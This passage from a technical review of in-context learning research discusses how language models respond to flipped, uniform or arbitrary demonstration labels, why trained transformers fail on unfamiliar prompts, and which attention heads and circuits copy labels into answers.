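That zero follows from the definition, because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, and no answer can match both. The table gives the more informative figures, which are how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the true label and how often it gave the flipped one after eight demonstrations. In the last two tasks, which ask how two sentences are related, flipping changed "entailment" to "neutral", "neutral" to "contradiction", and "contradiction" to "entailment".

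| Task | True label, ordinary demonstrations (%) | True label, changed demonstrations (%) | Demonstrated label, changed demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.7 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| MNLI | 77.6 | 58.9 | 27.0 |
| SNLI | 74.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |

On the sentiment tasks, the model gave the flipped label just over half the time, so the demonstrations had a large effect but did not fully replace the usual mapping. The effect was still growing with the number of demonstrations. One flipped demonstration lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the experiment can't show where the effect would stop growing.

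On the three-label tasks, the model mostly still gave the true label. Permutations may be harder than flips, but these tasks are also harder to begin with, since the model scores lower on them even with ordinary demonstrations.

A simple Bayesian predictor would have switched sooner. If the 92.5% accuracy on SST-2 reflects how reliably the model can tell praise from criticism, each flipped example should multiply the odds in favour of the flipped mapping by 0.925/0.075, or about 12. For eight examples to leave the model evenly split, the prior odds against that mapping would have to be roughly 500 million to one. The prior could be that strong, because each prompt opened with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment as "POS" or "NEG", which contradicts the flipped demonstrations.

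*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports more encouraging results for small models, including state-space models, which carry a fixed-size summary of the text forward instead of attending to every token. Demonstrations with flipped labels improved the scores of all the models it tested, down to 1.2 billion parameters. But a gain need not mean that a model has adopted the new mapping. On SST-2, Llama 3.1 8B gave the usual label about 90% of the time without demonstrations, so it scored only about 10% against the flipped labels. The demonstrations raised that score to 52.6%, a gain of more than 40 points that still left the model near chance.

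More demonstrations seem to help. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model long prompts, including one task in which they permuted three sentiment labels. They describe its behaviour with a Bayesian formula in which evidence builds up more slowly than the number of examples $N$:

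$$\log\frac{p(\text{new mapping}\mid\text{prompt})}{p(\text{usual mapping}\mid\text{prompt})}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the log of the prior odds, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ is a discount for repetition. When $\alpha$ is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier calculation. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and the same evidence as in the first example, overcoming prior odds of one in a million takes 40 examples instead of seven.

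The formula predicts that the model's behaviour will change slowly at first, then quickly, then level off. Bigelow and colleagues found this pattern, so the formula is better than a fixed count of three or seven at describing how behaviour depends on the number of examples. But if the examples were independent, a Bayesian predictor would have no reason to discount repetition, and the researchers estimated the discount from the model's behaviour. The formula also can't represent the order of the examples, because it uses only their number.

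### When all the labels are the same

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models of up to 8 billion parameters on prompts with eight demonstrations that all had the same label, such as "cat", followed by a query whose answer was "dog". Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when both labels appeared equally often.

Three of the smallest models scored only 51% to 56% with balanced labels, close to chance, so a modest bias towards "cat" could explain their collapse. The best evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, which fell from 86% to zero. Three of the models also fell to zero on a version with four animals, after scoring 78% to 92% with balanced labels. With random labels they scored 45% to 73% on that version, which is well above chance but too far below their balanced-label scores to support the claim that random labels barely matter.

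Liu accepts that, on a Bayesian account, identical labels are strong evidence for a task whose answer is always the same. The more contentious experiment used nonsense labels drawn from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". The four models gave these five words a combined probability of 42% to 67%, and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that a Bayesian predictor should treat such labels as uninformative and return to sensible answers.

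That argument assumes that the predictor gives weight only to meaningful tasks. A predictor of text would also give weight to the hypothesis that this list uses nonsense words as labels. After eight nonsense labels, another nonsense word is a much better guess than "dog". Liu also found that the correct answer could be read from the middle layers of a model before later layers replaced it. This is evidence about the mechanism, but a Bayesian account of the output doesn't require every layer to represent the final prediction.

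The effect of moving one demonstration is a better objection to a simple Bayesian account. When Liu placed a single correct example immediately before the query, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%, but the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect. A predictor that ignores order would treat the two prompts alike. The experiment shows extreme recency bias, since the last label outweighed the other seven.

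### Changing what training rewards

If the training distribution explains why models rely on the usual meanings of labels, a different distribution should change that reliance. In the two-mapping example, suppose that a small share of training sequences use flipped labels, and that the other demonstrations in a sequence reveal which mapping applies. The table shows how much a model's loss on each label would fall if it used those demonstrations.

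| Share of sequences with flipped labels | Reduction in loss per label (nats) |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.000002 |
| 1% | 0.017 |
| 50% | 0.37 |

When labels nearly always have their usual meaning in training, a model barely lowers its loss by checking whether the examples in a prompt use them differently. Checking would lower the loss at every label if training mixed the usual and changed meanings equally.

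Two kinds of further training with natural labels had the predicted effect. Min and colleagues tested MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large further trained on many tasks in few-shot format. Random labels lowered its score by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, a smaller drop than for most of the other models, which suggests that it had learned to ignore the pairing of inputs and labels. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version fine-tuned on tasks with instructions. No Flan-PaLM model fell below chance even when every label was flipped, so instruction tuning had made the models rely more on the labels' usual meanings.

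Instruction tuning also made the models better at learning arbitrary labels. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the PaLM model of the same size. A single scale from recognising a task to learning it can't describe both changes. Instruction tuning also doesn't always stop a model from following flipped labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which belongs to the instruction-tuned InstructGPT family, followed them better than any PaLM model.

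Symbol tuning changes the data in the opposite direction. In a separate paper introducing the method, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on demonstrations in which arbitrary symbols replaced the natural labels, so the models had to use the pairing of inputs and symbols. They reported that the models then followed flipped labels much better, even though the training had included none. The improvement seems to come from relying more on demonstrations in general, rather than from practice at reversing particular words.

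In *General-purpose in-context learning by meta-learning transformers* (2022), Kirsch and colleagues trained networks from scratch on image tasks. They created versions of each task by scrambling the images and permuting the labels. Networks trained on few versions memorised them, while those trained on enough versions learned to classify images from new tasks using the examples in the context. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that models used context more when each character had several possible labels.

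In these experiments, the researchers changed what the training data rewarded, and the weakness changed in the expected direction. This is the best evidence from work on labels for the training-objective account, but it doesn't show which algorithm the models learned.

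## What happens on prompts unlike the training data?

Besides flipping labels, a prompt can differ from the training text by containing inputs on an unfamiliar scale, posing a task that never occurred in training, changing tasks halfway or requiring two skills at once. The training-objective account is weakest on such prompts.

### Why the loss leaves some behaviour open

Because the training loss weights each context by how often it occurs, a context that never occurs in training contributes nothing to it. Two models can therefore have the same loss, even the lowest possible one, and give opposite answers in that context. Their architecture, starting weights and course of training then determine what they answer. (The fair coin in the earlier example is not such a case, because the two-coin model's training data could have produced any series of tosses.)

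Position encodings may cause failures on prompts longer than those used in training. GPT-2's architecture uses absolute position encodings, which assign a trainable vector to each position. If the longest training prompt has 40 demonstrations, the vectors for later positions don't affect the loss, so training leaves them at their random starting values. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) trained GPT-2-style networks on regression problems, using prompts of 40, 70 or 100 demonstrations. The error spiked when test prompts were longer than the training prompts. They conjecture that the untrained vectors are responsible, and cite other work in which removing position encodings helped with longer prompts. The training-objective account is consistent with this failure but doesn't predict it, since a network without such vectors could have the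 same training loss and no spike.

### A failure that follows from a formula

The main result of Zhang and colleagues is for a simpler network, whose failure we can calculate exactly. Each training prompt has its own weight vector $w$ and its own inputs, all drawn from bell curves centred on zero. The covariance matrix $\Lambda$ describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The label of an input $x$ is $w^\top x$, without noise. The network is a single linear attention layer, the kind whose weights von Oswald and colleagues set by hand to perform one gradient step.

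Zhang and colleagues prove that, from suitable starting weights, gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches the lowest loss this layer can have. The trained layer's answer to a query $x_q$ is then

$$\hat y=x_q^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}b,\qquad b=\frac{y_1x_1+\dots+y_Mx_M}{M},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{(N+1)\Lambda+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\,I}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations in a training prompt, $M$ is the number in the test prompt, $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the input variances, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With long training prompts, $\Gamma$ is close to $\Lambda$. The layer averages the products of inputs and labels, then divides by the variance of the training inputs. This is one gradient step from a starting weight of zero, with a step size that training has fitted to the training inputs.

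According to the formula, the layer still works when the weight vector was improbable in training or the labels are noisy. If the labels aren't a linear function of the inputs, it comes close to the best linear prediction, given enough demonstrations. With few demonstrations, it can fail when the query comes from a different distribution than they do, because it always predicts zero for a query at right angles to all of them.

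The layer fails when the inputs differ in scale from those in training. The table shows a case with a single weight and long prompts, where the training inputs have a variance of 1, the true weight is 2 and the query is 3.

| Test inputs multiplied by | Average squared input | Average input × label | Trained layer's answer | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
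| 2 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 54 | 6 |

If the inputs are $c$ times as large, the answer is $c^2$ times what it should be. Least squares avoids the error because it divides by the variance of the inputs in the prompt. With one weight, it estimates

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

Doubling the inputs also doubles their labels, so both sums quadruple and the estimate stays at 2. The trained layer instead divides by the training variance, which stays at 1 whatever the prompt contains.

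The training loss barely reflects this difference when prompts are long. In the one-weight case, if the weights also have a variance of 1, always answering zero gives a mean squared error of 1. The trained layer's error on its training data is $2/(N+2)$, or 0.048 with 40 demonstrations and 0.002 with 1,000, while least squares makes no error. But when the demonstrations' inputs double, the layer's error is about nine times that of always answering zero.

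The in-context gradient descent account predicts this failure. Larger inputs make the loss steeper, so an update with a fixed step size overshoots. The account predicts the direction and size of the error, and implies that rescaling the inputs before they enter the prompt would correct it. The training-objective account makes the same prediction only if we also specify the architecture, because least squares has a lower training loss than gradient descent.

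The layer still fails when the scale varies during training. Zhang and colleagues drew a new variance for each input component in each training prompt from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The layer can only apply one fixed correction to all prompts, and the correction that minimises the loss makes its answers a third of the right size on average. These prompts are exactly like the training data, so the failure comes from the architecture rather than from unfamiliar prompts.

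### Larger networks fail differently

The networks with GPT-2's architecture were more robust. Zhang and colleagues tested them on problems with 20 input components. Those trained on a single input variance handled moderate variation but failed when the inputs were two or three times as large. Training on varied inputs improved the results, though the networks were still less accurate than least squares at three times the usual scale.

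A network that repeated a gradient step of fixed size would do far worse. With a step size of 0.5, five steps bring the one-weight learner to 97% of the right answer on inputs of the usual scale. On inputs twice as large, its answer is double the right one, and on inputs three times as large, it is 526 times the right one.

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* reports a different failure in transformers that learn noiseless polynomials, where the demonstrations fully determine the function. It attributes the failure to two features of the architecture. The final normalisation rescales the network's vectors, which keeps the output within fixed limits, and attention concentrates on a small part of the context. A network with capped outputs gives answers that are too small when the right answer lies beyond the cap, whereas a network that takes repeated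 gradient steps overshoots. Both networks could predict well on the training distribution, so the training-objective account is compatible with either failure and doesn't predict which will occur.

### How many training tasks a network needs

A prompt may have familiar inputs but pose a task that was absent from training. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this by training transformers on a limited set of regression tasks. Each task was a fixed weight vector with eight components, and each prompt contained up to 16 noisy demonstrations of one task. They varied the number of tasks from a handful to about a million.

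They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. The first is Bayesian over the training tasks. It averages the training weight vectors, favouring those that fit the demonstrations, and has the lowest possible training loss. Because it averages, its estimates can't fall outside the range of the training weights. If the only training weights were 2 and −2, it would never estimate a weight above 2, even if every demonstration came from a weight of 3. The second is ridge regression, which is ideal when any weight vector can occur.

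With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer did well on those tasks and poorly on new ones, and its loss closely matched that of the Bayesian predictor. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression. Showing the network more sequences per task brought it closer to the Bayesian predictor when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, but closer to ridge regression above that threshold, even though ridge regression has a higher training loss.

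The training-objective account predicts that the transformer will fail on new tasks below the task-diversity threshold, and it predicts which wrong answers the transformer will give. It does not predict that the transformer will succeed on new tasks above the threshold. A network that fully minimised its training loss would still treat every prompt as one of its training tasks, and the transformer handles new tasks because it does not reach that minimum. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference on the training distribution cannot fully explain in-context learning.

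Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was simply storing so many tasks imprecisely. They replaced each task in the Bayesian predictor with a cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud width that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this predictor.

The threshold depends on several things besides the data. A smaller network reached it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. A penalty on large weights lowered it but also reduced accuracy somewhat. The threshold rose with the number of input components, from roughly 16,000 tasks with eight components to 65,000 with 32, a modest increase given how fast the range of possible tasks grows. No one could have calculated these thresholds from the training data and the loss alone.

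### Predicting the switch from loss and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of when networks switch between two predictors. The memorising predictor is the Bayesian predictor for the training tasks, and the generalising predictor is the one suited to all possible tasks. In this theory, a network's output is a weighted average of the two. A predictor gets more weight as training accumulates evidence that its loss is lower, and less weight the more complex it is. The memorising predictor becomes more complex as the number of training tasks grows.

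As a simplified example, suppose that memorising saves 0.01 units of loss per training sequence, but its extra complexity adds a penalty of 500 units. The network then switches to memorising after 50,000 sequences. If twice as many tasks halve the saving and double the complexity penalty, the switch comes after 200,000 sequences. The delay grows faster than the number of tasks, as Wurgaft and colleagues predicted and confirmed. The theory also explains why in-context learning faded with long training in the experiments of Singh and colleagues.

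Wurgaft and colleagues tested the full theory on regression, classification and guessing the mixture of balls in an urn. They fitted its three parameters to the networks' behaviour. They report that the theory then matched the networks' predictions almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions they had not used for the fitting, without access to the weights.

This raises a doubt about the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, because a network above it might just need much longer to memorise. They checked for this by training a small network four times as long, for 2 million steps, and the threshold didn't move. That is evidence against undertraining as the explanation near the threshold, but it doesn't rule out that networks trained on far more tasks would eventually memorise them, if the time required grows faster than the number of tasks.

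The theory improves considerably on the account based only on the training objective, because it predicts when a network will fail on new tasks. But it needs formulas for both predictors, and therefore a full description of the tasks. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a corpus of text into tasks, let alone count them. Azizian and Hasan also say that we lack a principled way to predict behaviour on new prompts from the properties of training data, and they try to provide one with their own theory.

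### When the task changes within a prompt

In all of these tests, each prompt contained a single task. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the task changes partway through a prompt. They trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions of two inputs, with only one function in each training sequence. The test prompts gave up to 20 demonstrations of a linear function, then up to 20 of a quadratic one, and ended with a query about the quadratic function.

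The earlier demonstrations interfered with the answer. With more than two quadratic demonstrations and no linear ones, the error was almost always near zero. Adding linear demonstrations at the start raised it, and adding quadratic ones afterwards lowered it again, with diminishing returns. Switching from quadratic to linear gave the same pattern. However, when the prompt had very few quadratic demonstrations, a few linear ones could reduce the error.

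The training-objective account is compatible with this interference but cannot predict it. Each function has two weights and the labels have no noise, so if a prompt mixes both kinds of demonstration and contains at least three in total, almost certainly no single function fits them all. Such a prompt has zero probability under the training distribution. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero, so even an ideal predictor has no defined answer.

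Averaged gradient descent predicts the pattern. Suppose the correct weight changes partway through the demonstrations, but a learner fits one weight to all of them equally. The table shows the learner's squared error on the new task as a share of its squared error if it kept the old weight.

| New demonstrations | After 2 old ones | After 10 old ones | After 20 old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
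| 10 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Rød and colleagues found that the first few old demonstrations cause most of the damage when only two new ones follow, but that the damage grows more evenly when 20 follow. Gradient descent on one demonstration at a time, with large steps, would overwrite what was learned from the old task after a few new demonstrations, however many old ones came before.

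That conclusion conflicts with Kossen and colleagues' finding that language models favoured whichever label mapping came last. The difference may be due to the training data. Text often changes subject, so a language model can learn to discount older material, whereas these transformers never saw a change during training. Rød and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large pretrained models. A sharper test would compare predictions for the same function when its demonstrations come first and when they come last, since averaged gradient descent gives the same answer either way.

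The order of training also mattered, which neither account explains by itself. Networks trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest from the linear demonstrations, while those that saw both kinds in random order throughout recovered least. The fast recovery may largely reflect forgetting, since the same networks were much worse at switching from quadratic to linear, as one would expect if they had come to treat most prompts as quadratic.

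### When a query requires two skills

Demonstrations of different tasks can also interfere when the query needs all of those tasks. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses arbitrary symbols to mark simple operations on words. In the example below, the asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and the hash sign means "swap the words".

| Kind of demonstration | Input | Output |
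|---|---|---|
| Opposites | `* Dry Lie` | Wet Stand |
| Swap | `Sad Less #` | Less Sad |
| Both | `* Eager Proud #` | Humble Listless |
| Query | `* Rich Humble #` | Proud Poor (correct answer) |

Researchers tested 12 open models, mostly with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on nine tasks that each combined separate skills. Adding demonstrations of the combined task improved performance, but adding demonstrations of the separate skills usually hurt it, even though they show exactly the operations that the query needs. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of demonstrations for each skill rose from two to 30.

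The wrong answers suggest a reason, since the models more often applied one skill alone to the query as demonstrations of that skill accumulated. The symbols seem to cause this confusion. When Liu and colleagues gave the combined demonstrations and the query different symbols, adding demonstrations of the separate skills had little effect.

The order of the demonstrations also affected accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested two of the models with the combined demonstrations placed first, in the middle, last or shuffled at random, and the accuracies were "drastically different". They therefore shuffled the demonstrations in their other tests and averaged over four shuffles, so their main results show the effect of the number of demonstrations but hide the effect of order.

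The training-objective account makes no definite prediction here, because the invented symbols had no such meanings in the training text. A model might have learned from text that the most frequent kind of item in a list is likely to come next, which would produce the observed errors. It might instead have learned that a symbol always calls for the same operation, which would prevent them. The in-context gradient descent account fits somewhat better. In a single gradient step from zero, each demonstration counts in proportion to its similarity to the query, so a large number of demonstrations that share one symbol with the query could outweigh a few that share both. But Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it doesn't predict how far accuracy drops.

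Showing the intermediate step in the combined demonstrations did not remove the harm. Some models then produced two steps but applied both operations in the second. A more explicit format worked better. It numbered the steps in every demonstration and used question marks to fill any step missing from a single-skill demonstration, so that each skill lined up with its place in the sequence. With 30 demonstrations of each skill and two of the combination, this format raised average accuracy over the ordinary prompt for 11 of the 12 models. Mixtral 8x7B improved from 71.2% to 87.5%, while the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 49.6% to 47.9%.

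## Which parts of a trained model produce these effects?

Most of the experiments so far infer a model's procedure from its answers. Researchers can also look for the procedure inside the model. They switch off attention heads, or copy internal vectors from one prompt's forward pass into another's, and measure how the answer changes.

### Induction heads

An induction head works with a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the token after it. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley", the vector at "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came before it. When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head finds the position with the matching record and raises the probability of "Dursley". Olsson and colleagues identify these heads by testing for this behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help.

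Induction heads appear after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, in the same period that the benefit of context rises abruptly and the training loss shows a visible bump. To test whether induction heads cause the rise, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each position's key, the vector that heads match against, could include information from the previous token. One-layer transformers, which normally can't form induction heads and gain little from context, gained much more with this change. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit of context. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational.

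The same induction heads also cause errors. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter". As the heads formed, the loss on "Potter" rose because the model now predicted "Dursley". Copying lowers the average loss but raises it wherever a text departs from its earlier pattern.

Literal copying can't solve the film-review prompt, because the arrow comes before "positive" twice and "negative" twice. A head that matched only the arrow would give both labels equal weight. With three negative demonstrations and one positive, it would favour "negative" for every query, which is majority-label bias. A useful head has to match the content of the reviews, and Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models have such "fuzzy" induction heads. These heads would copy flipped labels just as they copy correct ones.

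Induction heads seem to matter most when a task requires recalling items in order. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) found that several open models give the highest probability to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a repeated token. Removing heads with high induction scores substantially weakened this tendency, while removing random heads did not. Removing the high-scoring heads also impaired few-shot recall of lists in order more than removing random heads did. But in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments, removing induction heads had little effect on few-shot accuracy.

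### Labels as collection points

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, traced how information moves through GPT2-XL and GPT-J during classification. They propose that each label in the prompt collects information from its demonstration in the early layers, and that the final position reads it from the labels in the later layers. Blocking the labels from attending to earlier text in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably. Doing the same in the last five layers, or to random non-label words, had little effect. In the later layers, the amount of attention each label received predicted the answer well.

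They compare this process to logistic regression. The log-ratio of the attention on two labels is a linear function of the query's vector, as the log-odds are in logistic regression. But ordinary logistic regression finds its weights by minimising a loss on the examples, whereas here the weights are the difference between the two labels' key vectors, so the similarity is only in the form of the prediction.

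*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) summarises work by Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2023) as showing that a handful of heads carry a compact description of the task, called a task vector or function vector, to the query. In Yin and Steinhardt's experiments, removing heads of this kind sharply lowered few-shot accuracy. A description of the task would explain task recognition well, since "label the sentiment" is the same task even when the labels are random. To handle flipped or arbitrary labels, the vector would also have to specify which label goes with which class.

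### Matching the query to the demonstrations

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, looked for the attention heads that read the labels in Llama-7B and GPT-J, using prompts with two demonstrations labelled "foo" and two labelled "bar". In each model they found six heads that support "foo" and six that support "bar". They propose that these heads compare the query with each demonstration and copy the labels of those that match.

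They report that disabling these heads cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. But those figures average only the cases in which they disabled the heads for the correct label. When they disabled Llama's "foo" heads, accuracy fell from 86% to almost zero if the answer was "foo", but rose from 89% to 99% if it was "bar". The model could no longer output "foo", which is different from being unable to learn from demonstrations.

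Matching of this kind produces majority-label bias because attention adds up across demonstrations with the same label. Suppose a matching demonstration gets 2.7 times as much attention as a non-matching one. With two demonstrations per label, the correct label receives 73% of the attention. If the correct label has one demonstration and the other label has three, the correct label receives 47%, so the model leans towards the wrong answer.

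Yu and Ananiadou attribute recency bias to position encodings, which increase attention to later labels. When they removed the position term from the 12 heads, the standard deviation of accuracy across four arrangements of the demonstrations fell by 23% in Llama and 11% in GPT-J. They suggest that the rest arises partly in earlier layers, where the query's vector absorbs more from nearby demonstrations.

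However, their standard prompt always put the demonstrations with the correct label last. A model with a strong recency bias and no ability to match would also have scored well, so it is unclear how much of the original accuracy came from matching.

Errors can also arise when a model copies from the wrong demonstration. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) attributes eight (73%) of the failures it analysed to recency bias. But it counts any answer that matches a wrong demonstration's output, however early that demonstration appears, so the figure is better evidence of faulty copying than of recency. The paper also reports more direct evidence about recency effects, which were 43% stronger on tasks where the model had little prior knowledge.

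### Heads that copy false labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied prompts in which every demonstration had a wrong label, assigned by a consistent permutation of the correct ones. They read off an answer after each layer, as if the model ended there. Accuracy was similar with correct and permuted labels in the early layers, then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all the datasets.

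Disabling all of GPT-J's attention heads after layer 16 raised its accuracy with permuted labels from 37.4% to 47.6%. With correct labels, accuracy fell only from 65.5% to 64.5%. However, disabling the late heads of GPT-NeoX, a larger model, did not improve its accuracy with permuted labels.

In a more precise test, Halawi and colleagues removed five attention heads from GPT-J. They used a toy task to choose heads that attend to the labels of earlier inputs in the same class as the query. Across 14 other datasets, removing these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels. Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy with false labels.

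These heads, which Halawi and colleagues call "false induction heads", behave like fuzzy induction heads. Whether their effect counts as a failure depends on whether the user wants the true label or the demonstrated one. Copying makes sense for predicting text, because a list that has mislabelled ten items in the same way will probably mislabel the eleventh. Halawi and colleagues also found that stopping the model's computation at an earlier layer helped on most datasets even with correct labels, which they suggest may reflect a mismatch between the pretraining objective and few-shot tasks.

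### A circuit from demonstrations to answer

Gao and Gao combine several of these parts into one account. They studied three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using short sentences from two classes and mostly arbitrary labels. In Qwen3-4B, the process works as follows.

1. About 20 "writer" heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence into the vector at its label. That vector then holds both the class and the label.
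2. At the end of the prompt, two heads compute the class of the query.
3. About 90 "reader" heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with the classes stored at the labels, and copy the labels that match.
4. A signal that some label has appeared more than once acts as a gate on this reading. Without the signal, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful.
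5. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the probability of the most recent label.
6. Heads in the last six layers and other late components turn the result into label probabilities.

Gao and Gao tested these steps with pairs of prompts that differed only in one sentence, label or query. They copied selected vectors from one forward pass into the other and measured how far the margin moved. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average over a set of prompts. They chose the groups of readers and brakes using one set of prompts and tested them on another. The table shows four of the results for Qwen3-4B.

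| Intervention | Change in margin (nats) | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class | −2.87 | +0.08 with a new sentence from the same class |
| Give the two query heads the outputs they produce for a query of the other class | −0.53 | Less than 0.05 with random pairs of heads |
| Remove 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 with 20 random heads |
| Remove 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 with 24 random heads |

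Gao and Gao also tested the stored class and the stored label separately. In attention, keys determine which positions match, and values determine what gets copied. When the researchers changed a sentence's class, the keys of the eight sharpest readers accounted for −0.55 nats of the effect and their values for +0.10. When they swapped the labels, the values accounted for −2.16 nats and the keys for +0.56. This is good evidence that the model uses the class for matching and the label for copying.

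The evidence that particular writer heads matter is weaker. Removing six named writers did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers. Readers also matter mainly as a group, since removing any one of them raised the loss by at most 0.09 nats. This may be why *Task Schema and Binding*, which disabled heads one at a time, found no critical head.

Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads they had identified were enough on their own. They kept those heads and replaced the outputs of all the others at the query position. With 79 heads, about 60% of the margin remained. With 189 heads, the margin was larger than in the intact model, by 0.89 nats with arbitrary symbols and 1.26 nats with rare words. The 189 heads are enough to produce the right answers, but they don't reproduce the model's confidence, because the test also removed heads that reduce the margin.

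### What the brakes do to order

The readers themselves have a recency bias. Their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last, while a single reader's scores are only 0.2 to 0.4 nats higher for labels of the matching class.

Suppose that, in the film-review prompt, a reader's score is 0.4 nats higher for a matching review and rises by 0.2 nats from each review to the next. In the original order, "positive" gets 1.8 times as much attention as "negative". In the reordered prompt, which ends with two negative reviews, both labels get the same amount because the position effect cancels the effect of the match.

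Brake heads counteract this bias. With the 24 brakes removed, Qwen3-4B favoured whichever label came last. With them in place, reordering 12 demonstrations left the average margin unchanged but shifted the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. As in Chaudhry and Gadkari's shuffling test, the unchanged average is weak evidence by itself. A better test compares how the margin depends on the position of the last matching demonstration with and without the brakes. The brakes remove a general bias towards recent labels but leave large order effects on individual prompts.

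Heads that act as brakes can reduce the loss even when they lower the average margin for the correct answer. Suppose that with the brakes, the margin is 1 nat in both of two orders, and that without them it is 5 nats in one order and −1 in the other. Removing the brakes doubles the average margin, from 1 to 2 nats, but also raises the average loss from 0.31 to 0.66 nats. Training on loss could therefore favour brakes if text often contains lists in which the last label is a poor guide to the next.

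Gao and Gao tried to strengthen the brakes by fine-tuning the model on prompts with many demonstrations, where they expected recency bias to raise the loss, but the brakes didn't change. The fine-tuning lasted only 400 steps, so this result doesn't rule out a role for the loss over a full training run. How the brakes arise is still unknown.

### Flipped labels in larger models

The circuit may also explain why larger models follow flipped labels more closely. Gao and Gao gave four sizes of Qwen3 the same sentences with ordinary word labels, such as "animal" and "food", and with those labels swapped. In both cases they counted the label shown in the demonstrations as correct. Half the sum of the two margins measures how strongly the model follows the demonstrations, and half the difference measures how strongly it follows the meaning of the labels. All figures in the table are in nats.

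| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with ordinary labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Part that follows the demonstrations | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Part that follows the meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Combined effect of brakes on meaning | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

Models of every size had readers, brakes and a working gate. In the smallest model, the two parts of the margin almost cancel when the labels are flipped. The part that follows the demonstrations grows faster with model size than the other part, so larger models increasingly favour the flipped label. This fits Kossen and colleagues' finding that small models respond to flipped labels, and suggests that following them does not require a new component.

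Gao and Gao single out the brakes that suppress the meaning of the labels, because their combined effect grows with each increase in model size, as does the flipped-label margin. But the combined effect of the readers also grows with each increase, from 2.1 to 5.9 nats. With only four models, all from one family, the data can't show which group is responsible.

Instruction tuning multiplied both parts of the margin by about 2.5 in Qwen3-4B and left their ratio almost unchanged.

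### A gate that appears when training rewards it

The gate explains why one demonstration per label is often too few. Accuracy was about 20% with one demonstration per label, between 60% and 80% with two, and 96% with six. A label that appeared only once was still retrieved correctly as long as other labels in the prompt repeated.

To find out why models have a gate, Gao and Gao trained a transformer with 3.4 million parameters from scratch on artificial sentences and labels. In one version of the training data, the demonstrations always predicted the query's label, whether or not any label repeated. The model learned to retrieve labels but formed no gate. Training only on prompts with repeated labels produced the same result.

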